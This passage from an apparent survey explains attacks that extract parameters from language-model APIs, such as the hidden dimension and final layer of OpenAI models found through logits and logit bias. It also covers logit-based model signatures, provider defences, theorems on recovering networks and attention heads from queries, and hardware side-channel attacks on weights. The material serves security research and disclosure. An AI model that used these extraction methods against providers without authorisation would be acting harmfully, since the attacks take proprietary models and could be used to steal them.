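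For a real model, the attacker collects logits for slightly more than h prompts. Because of rounding, no set of logits is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each, called its singular value. For the table above, the singular values are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0. If the service returned the last logit as −0.99 instead of −1, the third singular value would be about 0.004. The attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one singular value to the next, which here still comes after the second.

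### Recovering the matrix up to a transformation

The same logits also reveal W up to multiplication by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Writing the first two sets side by side gives each token a row of two numbers: (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 5) for D. These rows form the matrix W·G, where G has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The columns of G are the two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. Singular value decomposition also gives W multiplied by an unknown matrix, but it uses all the prompts at once and is more precise.

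No number of queries would determine G completely, because the earlier layers can compensate for it. Suppose a copy of the model used the recovered rows and produced the hidden vector (0.6, −0.2) for the third prompt. Its logit for A would be 0.6·1 − 0.2·3 = 0, as in the original, and the other three logits would match too. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can similarly leave the outputs unchanged, but here the change can also mix the hidden numbers with each other.

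Normalisation layers reduce this freedom. But Carlini and colleagues proved that in the common Transformer designs some rotations of the hidden vector always remain undetectable, so nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs. Their practical method does not recover any of G. For LLaMA 65B, G would have about 67 million entries, a quarter as many as W.

They suggest a possible way to find G. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and a wrong G would give weights that don't fit that coarse format. Finding the right G this way is NP-hard in general, though particular cases could be easier.

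### Checks on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models, whose true parameters anyone can inspect. To measure the error, they chose the G that best fit the recovered matrix to the true one and calculated the root-mean-square difference between the entries.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured | Error in matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
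| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix differed from the true one by about 2 × 10⁻², which is at least 30 times the error in any row of the table.

The measurement for GPT-2 Small was correct in a sense, even though it fell short of the model's 768 dimensions. When the team examined the model's hidden vectors over 10,000 queries, they found only 757 independent directions. All 768 appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, but the weakest dozen or so contributed so little that rounding normally hides them. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions the model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its designers gave it.

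An attacker can also use the logits to tell which kind of normalisation comes before the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden numbers, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed bias, which restores it. If the attacker subtracts the average set of logits from every set, the bias cancels and the measured dimension falls by one. RMSNorm, the main alternative, doesn't subtract the average, so the dimension stays the same. This test gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

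### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. Some services returned log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The team showed that an attacker could reconstruct complete logits from these restricted outputs.

They attacked five models that OpenAI was offering on 1 January 2024, the only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. The costs below are upper limits in US dollars.

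| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The matrices for ada and babbage had errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, similar to those for GPT-2. For the other three models, the team deliberately did not extract the matrix and only estimated what extraction would cost. The paper's figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

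Finding the dimension is cheaper than finding the whole matrix because it requires logits for only slightly more than h tokens, rather than for every token in the vocabulary.

The matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million of the model's 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Because G is unknown, the attack would determine only about 195 million independent numbers. The matrix makes up a much larger share of small models such as Pythia 70M, where the last layer holds about 26 million parameters, more than a third of the total.

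The method has no obvious extension to a second layer. It works because the logits are a linear function of the hidden vector, but the layers that produce that vector, such as attention layers, are nonlinear and require different methods. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise parameters from a deployed Transformer through its public interface. The hidden dimension is also a clue to a model's overall size, which OpenAI and Google had been keeping secret.

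### Disclosure and defences

In an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team explains that they thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published the attack after these changes and deleted the data they had extracted. They withheld the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

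Both companies restricted the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, since Carlini and colleagues could also reconstruct logits without log-probabilities, at roughly ten times the cost. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because the company had never offered logit bias.

The paper discusses several other defences, most of which would make the service worse or more expensive to run.

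| Defence | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Customers use it to control or restrict what a model writes |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Customers can block tokens but can't make them more or less likely |
| Add noise to the logits | The scores become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias queries for each prompt | The provider has to track all customers' queries together, which creates privacy risks |
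| Look for suspicious patterns of queries | Attackers have often evaded such detectors |
| Put a nonlinear step before a wider last layer | The new last layer is very large |

The team also disguised GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension by adding extra columns to its final matrix and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the predictions much. The model then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

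### Using the leak to check on providers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they take a more favourable view of it, arguing that customers can use it to find out which model a company is really running.

In the four-token example, every set of logits satisfies two equations, C = A + B and D = 2A − B. The logits (2, 1, 3, 3) could have come from this model, but (2, 1, 3, 4) could not. Logits from a model with a different final matrix would satisfy different equations. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all possible outputs the model's image, and use it as a signature. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M and compared it with the images of several models. It matched only the image of the checkpoint that produced it, not those of the checkpoints saved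 just before and after.

An auditor could use this to detect unannounced changes. If a model's logits change but its image doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction it adds to every prompt, or retrained only the earlier layers. If the image changes as well, the provider has changed the final matrix. The test could also expose a company that secretly sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A dishonest company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

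Carlini and colleagues also estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs make the dimension look larger than it is. The first reason is weak, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. They learned the exact dimension of an earlier version of gpt-3.5-turbo but could not publish it, so the guess remains unconfirmed.

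Finlayson and colleagues concluded that providers didn't need to change their interfaces. Knowing the hidden dimension does little to help a competitor build a better model, and customers who can detect changes have a reason to trust the provider. They also acknowledged that knowing the image makes further attacks easier. In the example, anyone who knows the two equations can calculate the logits of C and D from those of A and B. With a real model, an attacker who knows the image needs only about h logits to calculate the rest, which speeds up distillation and attempts to reconstruct secret prompts.

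### Signatures that are harder to forge

The equations are poor evidence in a dispute, because anyone who has extracted them can invent outputs that satisfy them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a stricter test in the normalisation layer. This layer gives every hidden vector nearly the same length before a fixed rescaling, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The later steps stretch and rotate the sphere into an ellipsoid.

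Suppose the example model always produced hidden vectors of length 1. The hidden vector is (A, C − A), so the logits would also have to satisfy

A² + (C − A)² = 1

Plotting A against C gives an ellipse. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) produces the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4), which lie on it. The logits (2, 1, 3, 3) satisfy the two linear equations but lie far from the ellipse.

To forge an output by any known method, an attacker must first work out the ellipse, which takes about h²/2 complete outputs instead of about h. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting them would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling h makes it 64 times as long. The researchers fitted the ellipse of a model with a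 hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from small tests, they estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against relying on an extrapolation that long.

They imagine a law that requires each provider to give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. The check would authenticate each token's scores separately, so someone could still assemble a false text from genuine outputs. The third party could catch this by using the information that log-probabilities carry about the preceding text to check whether the pieces belong together.

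In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (June 2026), Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues extended the idea to an interface that returns no scores, only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. In the example, A's logit is always the average of B's and D's, so A always ranks between them, which rules out 16 of the 24 possible orders. The paper shows that a real model can produce only a tiny fraction of all orders. For Pythia 70M, the number of possible orders has about 215,000 digits, while the number that the model could produce has about 3,500.

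This signature is sensitive to tiny weight changes. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the complete rankings that the researchers tested. They also proved that finding a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, even for an attacker who has every ranking the model can produce. The proof covers the worst case, and they acknowledge that typical cases might be easier. When they tried to fit more than about 50 rankings from a small random matrix, they usually failed.

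An attacker can still approximate the last layer from complete rankings of the tokens. Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move together in the ranking, so the attacker can apply singular value decomposition to the ranks instead of the logits. Researchers had previously assumed that such attacks needed log-probabilities. On Pythia 70M, the method recovered the hidden dimension and an approximation of the final matrix, but the approximation was too inaccurate to forge the signature. The method assumes that every token's logit varies by a similar amount, which held well in practice, and that the hidden vectors roughly follow a bell curve, which did not.

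A provider can avoid the leak by returning only the highest-ranked tokens. For half of the 100 Pythia 70M rankings tested, about the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a closely related model trained on similar data. An attacker needed about 16,000 tokens to recover a matrix closer to the true one than the related model's matrix was. A provider could choose any limit between these two numbers and reveal its model's signature without exposing the matrix.

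One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This would stop their own attack, but the work on rankings shows that letting customers ban tokens also reveals the ranking.

### Numerical precision from 20 scores

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that a few log-probabilities can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits, although recovering a matrix takes far more. The method works because every log-probability in an answer equals a logit minus the same constant.

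Suppose a very coarse format can store only multiples of 0.25, and a model with three tokens has logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The constant is then about 2.778, and the log-probabilities are −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. Adding 2.778 to all three gives multiples of 0.25 again. If the first logit had been 2.31, no constant would have worked for all three. Real formats have finer steps for smaller numbers, but the test is the same. With 20 log-probabilities, a constant is very unlikely to fit all of them by chance.

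Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format that stores values near 14 in steps of about 0.06. The precision of the logits doesn't establish the precision of the weights, since a model can use different formats in different layers. The test could still help customers notice if a provider switched to cheaper, less precise arithmetic without telling them. Adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities would defeat it.

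### What providers reveal in 2026

These methods depend on outputs that the largest companies have been withdrawing. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. A post on the company's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, states that log-probabilities have been unavailable for its reasoning models since o1-preview.

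The withdrawal was not entirely consistent. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in spring 2026 and still got some log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. Requests for more than one alternative token often failed with a server error, and they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had intended this.

Google, by contrast, at first expanded access to log-probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, the company's cloud service, so that developers could see likely alternatives to each output token. In 2026 a user reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that day but now failed with an error that the model didn't support them. A later post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest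 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, describes the same problem with newer models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities.

Finlayson and colleagues presume that providers withdrew log-probabilities to prevent attacks such as these. The change also affected developers who used the scores to judge a model's confidence, and outsiders who might have used them to check its signature or precision. Distillation remains possible without the scores because it needs only the text that a model writes. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) transferred 96% of a small model's added mathematical ability by training a copy on its written solutions, compared with 12% when they used only its top scores.

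## What can be proved about recovering networks and attention layers from queries

The evidence for most of the attacks on deep networks is experimental. The attacks worked on the networks their inventors tried, but several failed on deeper ones. A proof can establish in advance which networks an attacker can recover, but it has to address two separate questions. The first is whether knowing a network's output for every possible input would be enough to determine its parameters. The second is whether an attacker can find the parameters with a feasible number of queries and amount of computing.

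### When outputs determine the parameters

The outputs of a sigmoid network of any depth almost always determine its parameters. Fefferman (1994) proved this in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* for the activation tanh(z/2), a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. If two such networks give the same outputs for all inputs, they have the same number of layers, neurons in each layer, weights and biases, apart from the order of the neurons and some signs. The signs can differ because the next layer can compensate for a flipped neuron, as with the ordinary sigmoid. Rescaling a neuron would change the outputs here, although it makes no difference in a ReLU network.

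The proof, which Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, had outlined earlier, extends the network to inputs that are complex numbers. For such numbers, tanh(z/2) becomes infinite whenever z is an odd multiple of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight 2 and bias 1 therefore becomes infinite at the inputs

t = −0.5 ± 1.57i, −0.5 ± 4.71i, −0.5 ± 7.85i, …

These points, called poles, are 3.14 apart. That distance is 2π divided by the absolute value of the weight, so the weight is 2 or −2. Their real part, −0.5, is minus the bias divided by the weight, so the bias is half the weight.

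In a deeper network, infinitely many poles of the second-layer neurons crowd around each first-layer pole, and third-layer poles crowd around each second-layer pole. You can count the layers by repeatedly deleting every point that has no others crowded around it, until none are left. The last points deleted belong to the first layer.

Fefferman's proof assumes that no weight or bias is zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer aren't in a simple ratio such as 1 to 2. Without these conditions, the poles of two neurons might form one evenly spaced row, as the odd and even numbers do, and look like the poles of a single neuron. Almost all networks meet these conditions.

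An attacker can't use the proof as a method, because it requires the exact output for every input. Extending the outputs from real inputs to complex ones can turn tiny errors into enormous ones. Rolnick and Körding's theorem about the borders of ReLU neurons answers the same question for ReLU networks, with the exceptions described earlier.

### Why it matters who chooses the inputs

Even a three-neuron network can be infeasible to recover from a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Blum and Rivest proved this in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold.

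They turned a known hard puzzle into a list of examples for this network. The puzzle is to divide some people into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely on one team. With three people and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the examples are as follows.

| Inputs | What they stand for | Required label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | nobody | + |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | each person | − |
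| (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) | each group | + |

Each hidden neuron corresponds to a plane, and each plane can cut some of the negative points off from (0, 0, 0). People whose points are cut off by the same plane form a team. If one plane cut off both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it would also cut off their sum, (1, 1, 0), which must stay on the positive side. So the planes can separate the labels only if the teams split every group. Here, it works to put person 2 on one team and persons 1 and 3 on the other. Six more examples stop the output neuron from combining the planes in some other way.

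A fast method for fitting every such list would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. Blum and Rivest left open whether the result also holds for sigmoid neurons.

Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, proved that an attacker who has examples and can also choose inputs to query can learn threshold networks with up to four hidden neurons in polynomial time. The proof guarantees only an approximate copy, which with high probability is rarely wrong on inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

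The method starts with a positive and a negative example and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on some hidden neuron's plane. Further points nearby determine the whole plane. Baum and Lang explain in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* that the guarantee doesn't extend to larger networks because several planes can pass between the same two examples. In an unfavourable network, the search may therefore keep finding some neurons and never reach the others.

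This rarely happened in their tests on random networks. In each of five trials on networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, they found at least 197 of the hidden neurons, and the copies were at least 98% accurate. On two smaller problems, the method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while 150 hours of ordinary training produced networks that fitted only 90% of their training examples.

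They also tried a network that computes whether 200 bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They found only 46 of its 200 planes, but the copy was 99.7% accurate. The missing planes matter only for inputs with many more ones than zeros or the reverse, which are rare among random bits. Although the function is defined on bits, the search for planes required inputs between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees for ReLU networks

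For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the guarantee depends on how much the attacker can assume about the weights. In 2021, Chen and colleagues assumed only a limit on the size of the weights and biases, and proved that an attacker can approximate any such network in polynomial time. The copy's average squared error is at most ε on inputs drawn from a bell curve, and the number of queries grows as a power of 1/ε.

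Exact recovery is impossible without further assumptions, because narrower bumps take more queries to find and a network can always have a narrower one. Finding a bump of width 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand queries. But the copy can leave out a narrow bump of limited height with little effect on the average error. Chen and colleagues proved that the closely spaced bends in such a bump come from clusters of similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can replace each cluster. Their algorithm measures gradients at regular intervals along a line, treats the differences between them as candidate neurons, and fits a combination of the candidates to the network's outputs.

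Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, obtained exact recovery under conditions that rule out coincidences like the bump, where the output follows the same linear function on both sides. These conditions exclude only a negligible share of networks. For a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, the algorithm needs on the order of h(d + log(1/δ)) queries, where δ measures the margin by which the network meets the conditions. The algorithm works for any number of hidden neurons, whereas the method of Milli and colleagues allows no more neurons than inputs.

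Daniely and Granot also avoided searching for the signs. The two versions of a neuron differ only by a linear term, so an attacker who chose the wrong sign can correct the copy by adding that term. The copy then gives the same output as the network on every input, even though some of its neurons have the wrong sign.

They proved a similar result for two hidden layers, under two more conditions. The first layer can't have more neurons than the network has inputs, and a small change in any first-layer neuron's output must always affect the final output. Most networks meet the second condition if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first.

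These proofs require exact arithmetic. Daniely and Granot argue that their conditions are mild because adding a random number of up to 2^−d to each weight satisfies them with near certainty. With d = 784 inputs, that number is at most about 10^−236. In 64-bit arithmetic, a weight near 1 can't change by less than about 10^−16, so rounding would erase the adjustment. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also assume infinitely precise arithmetic in their analysis of sign recovery, though they expect the precision an attacker needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

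### One attention head

None of these theorems covers attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each token enters an attention layer as a vector of d numbers. The layer consists of several heads, and each head computes a weighted average over the tokens. To produce its output at the last token, x_N, a head first gives every token xᵢ a score,

sᵢ = xᵢᵀ W x_N

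where W is a d × d matrix of parameters. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights α₁, …, α_N that add up to one. In the simplified version that theorists study, the output is a single number,

α₁(v·x₁) + … + α_N(v·x_N)

where v is a vector of d parameters. Designers usually build W as the product of two smaller matrices, but the output depends only on the product, so no query can separate them.

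*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, January 2026) proves that d² + d queries are enough to recover W and v exactly, provided that v isn't zero. If the sequence is a single token x, that token gets all the weight and the output is v·x, so d queries reveal v. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The attacker can invert this function, as in the 2016 attacks, and get a linear equation in the entries of W.

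Suppose that d = 2 and the attacker has already found v = (2, 1). The attacker then submits a query whose first token is (2, 0) and whose last token is (1, 0). The output would be 4 if the first token had all the weight and 2 if the last token did. The actual output is 3.462, so the weight on the first token is (3.462 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.731. The difference between the tokens' scores is then ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1. Because the tokens differ by (1, 0), this difference is the top-left entry of W. Three more queries give the other entries.

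| First token | Last token | Output | Weight on first token | Entry of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 3.462 | 0.731 | row 1, column 1: 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.622 | 0.622 | row 2, column 1: 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.538 | 0.269 | row 1, column 2: −1 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.881 | 0.881 | row 2, column 2: 2 |

A head is easier to recover than a layer of ReLU neurons because the attacker doesn't have to search for bends or work out signs. In large models, recovering a head can also take far fewer than d² queries. If each token is represented by 4,096 numbers and the two matrices that make up W have an inner dimension of 128, W has 16.8 million entries but is determined by far fewer independent numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the number of queries is then a constant times the product of these two dimensions, which here is about 524,000 (128 × 4,096).

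They also considered outputs with small errors. The logistic function is hard to invert when one token gets nearly all the weight, so the attacker scales the tokens to keep the scores within 0.5 of each other. The proof still requires high precision. For example, with d = 4,096, a matrix W of overall size 10, and a v whose nonzero entries are all at least 0.01, the outputs must be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee a total error of 0.1 in W. An attack might succeed with less precision, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

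A similar method works if the attacker sees only whether the output is positive. The attacker gradually changes the two tokens until the label flips, then calculates an entry of W from the point where it flips. This method requires every entry of v to be clearly different from zero, and it recovers v only up to scale.

In a Transformer, a feed-forward block follows the attention layer. If this block uses ReLUs without biases, the attacker can cancel its effect by submitting each sequence twice, the second time with every number negated. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so the scores stay the same, but the input to every ReLU changes from z to −z. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the two outputs leaves only the attention. Shi and Fu used pairs of opposite inputs in a similar way on gated blocks.

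To recover the feed-forward block, the attacker can bypass the attention with one-token sequences and apply a method for ReLU networks. Milli and colleagues' method doesn't cover most of these blocks, because they have several times as many neurons as inputs. Daniely and Granot's method doesn't directly apply to networks without biases, though Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that it could be adapted.

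### Several heads

A layer with several heads adds up their outputs, and the attacker sees only the total. If two heads have the same W, they always give the tokens the same weights, so the total depends only on the sum of their vectors v. Heads with v = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1) would then produce the same total as heads with (1, 1) and (1, 0), or a single head with (2, 1). Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that queries can't determine the parameters of several heads without further assumptions.

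They gave one sufficient assumption: each head responds only to its own set of directions in the token space, and the sets are perpendicular to each other. An attacker who knows these directions can choose tokens that affect one head at a time. But ordinary training doesn't force the heads to divide the space this way, and an attacker wouldn't normally know the directions.

Kim and Kim removed this assumption in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (August 2026). They treat heads with the same W as one head, add up their vectors, and ignore any head whose total is zero. The attacker can recover all the remaining heads.

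To separate the heads, the attacker submits one token q + u followed by m copies of another token, q, and subtracts the output for q alone. The result is

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + c₂r₂/(m + r₂) + …

with one term for each head. Here r is the exponential of uᵀWq, and c is u·v. Adding copies of q draws attention away from q + u, at a rate that depends on the head.

Suppose there are two heads and the attacker measures R(1) = 1.75, R(2) = 1.267, R(3) = 1 and R(4) = 0.829. The sum of two such terms is a fraction with four unknown coefficients, and the four measurements give

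R(m) = (5m + 9) / (m² + 4m + 3) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3)

So one head has r = 1 and c = 2, and the other has r = 3 and c = 1. The logarithm of r is uᵀWq, which is 0 for the first of these heads and about 1.1 for the second.

Repeating this for other choices of u and q gives more such values, but in no particular order. If a second direction gives 0.5 and 2, the attacker doesn't know which value belongs to which head. A further query with the two directions added gives 1.6 and 2. These are 1.1 + 0.5 and 0 + 2, so the attacker can match 0.5 with 1.1 and 2 with 0. Once the values are matched, the attacker can solve linear equations for each head's W and v.

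For H heads, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about four per parameter. It works with probability one if the outputs and all calculations are exact. The attacker needs to know H or an upper limit on it.

Kim and Kim tested the method on randomly generated heads, not trained ones. With 180-digit arithmetic, it recovered every head, including those in layers with eight heads and 132,096 parameters. They then rounded only the outputs to ordinary 64-bit precision and counted a recovery as successful if the error was below 0.01.

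| Numbers per token | Heads | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 of 100 |

The attacks on deep ReLU networks also used 64-bit outputs, but here that precision isn't enough for even a handful of heads. This is probably because heads with similar values of r produce nearly identical curves, so a tiny error in the total can greatly change how the method divides that total among the heads. In tests with deliberately added errors, the parameter error grew in proportion to the output error, but the factor varied by more than eight orders of magnitude.

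Kim and Kim also extended the method to a Transformer with one attention layer and a ReLU block without biases, even if the block has more neurons than inputs. In this case, they proved only that the attack finishes after a finite number of queries.

### From the theorems to trained Transformers

The theorems on attention assume that the attacker can choose any vectors as tokens and read the layer's exact output, which users of a language model can't do. Kim and Kim's method also requires all copies of a repeated token to get the same score, which wouldn't happen in most language models because they encode each token's position. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that their simplified setting has no immediate practical implications.

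*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) comes closer to the structure of real models by attacking a complete block with several heads, a feed-forward part, normalisation, and shortcuts that add each part's input to its output. The attacker can't query the attention or the feed-forward part separately, so methods designed for one of them alone don't directly apply. The attack uses the block's output at the last token to recover parameters that reproduce the block's behaviour. It still requires a known architecture and inputs without position information.

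No published experiment appears to have recovered an inner layer of a trained Transformer using only the full model's outputs. The closest tests, by Shi and Fu and in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, gave the attacker direct access to each feed-forward block.

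## Combining equations with physical measurements of the hardware

Someone who has the device a neural network runs on can learn about the network's inner layers, without special access to them, by taking measurements while the chip computes. Companies increasingly install trained networks in cameras, drones and cars, whose owners can take such measurements. The chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. A measurement taken during one multiplication depends mainly on that multiplication, whereas the network's output mixes the effects of all its weights.

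Some attackers have used this leakage to estimate each weight directly, by comparing the measurements with what different candidate weights would produce. Others have used it to learn only whether a given ReLU is on or off, then used that bit to set up equations for the weights.

### Estimating the weights directly

Chips store numbers in binary, and a common simplification is that leakage rises with the number of ones in the result. Suppose a neuron multiplies a known input by a secret weight of 3. The table shows four noisy measurements, in arbitrary units, and the number of ones that each of three candidate weights would produce. For example, with an input of 5, a weight of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary.

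| Input | Measurement | Ones if weight is 3 | Ones if weight is 5 | Ones if weight is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The attacker calculates the correlation between the measurements and each prediction, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5. A weight of 6 fits exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. This ambiguity mostly affects the first weight in a neuron's sum, because the chip adds each later product to a running total, which usually makes the predictions differ.

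The measurements come from the multiplications the chip performs, so they can also reveal the scale of a neuron's weights, which outputs alone can't determine in a ReLU network.

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the approach on two simple processors similar to those in wearables and smart-home devices. It didn't require knowing the network's architecture in advance. Each neuron left a recognisable pattern in the measurements, and the activation functions took different amounts of time. On one processor, a ReLU took about 6 microseconds and a sigmoid about 189 on average.

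Reading only the leading binary digits of a weight of 0.89 gave 0.890625. A copy of a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original, despite an average weight error of 0.0025. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the copy was 78.11% accurate and the original 78.47%. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than agreement on labels, since two networks can make equally many mistakes on different images.

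Batina and colleagues argued that weights can be easier to recover than cipher keys, because a slightly wrong weight is still useful. They also said the attack scales linearly with the network's size.

Exact recovery remains much more limited. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one first-layer weight in a network with 67 weights. They first used 50,000 measurements with known weights to learn how the chip leaked information, and then 263 measurements of the target were enough. Both steps used the same physical board, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on another.

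Graphics processors are harder to attack, partly because they do many calculations at once. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the BarraCUDA attack on a small NVIDIA graphics processor took about 15 million measurements over ten days.

### Why weights are harder to recover than cipher keys

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* disputes the optimistic view of these attacks. Its experiments simulate an ideal attacker who gets noise-free measurements of how many bits change each time a neuron's running total is updated. The table shows how many measurements this attacker needed to copy three image classifiers closely enough to match their accuracy. For comparison, the attacker could recover the full key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten measurements.

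| Target | Layers with weights | Weights | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The ResNet-18 attack failed in the penultimate layer, and the computing for that one run would have cost more than $5,000. Recovering every weight exactly was even harder, and 150,000 measurements still left errors in the smallest network.

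One cause is the coarse rounding of the 16-bit numbers that all three classifiers use. Suppose a neuron's running total is 8 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.5 brings the total to 8.5. The next larger 16-bit weight, about 0.5005, gives 8.5005, which the chip also rounds to 8.5. Both weights then produce the same leakage, so this input doesn't distinguish them. In the simulations, neighbouring weights collided in this way for about half of the inputs at the second weight in a sum, and for nearly all inputs late in long sums.

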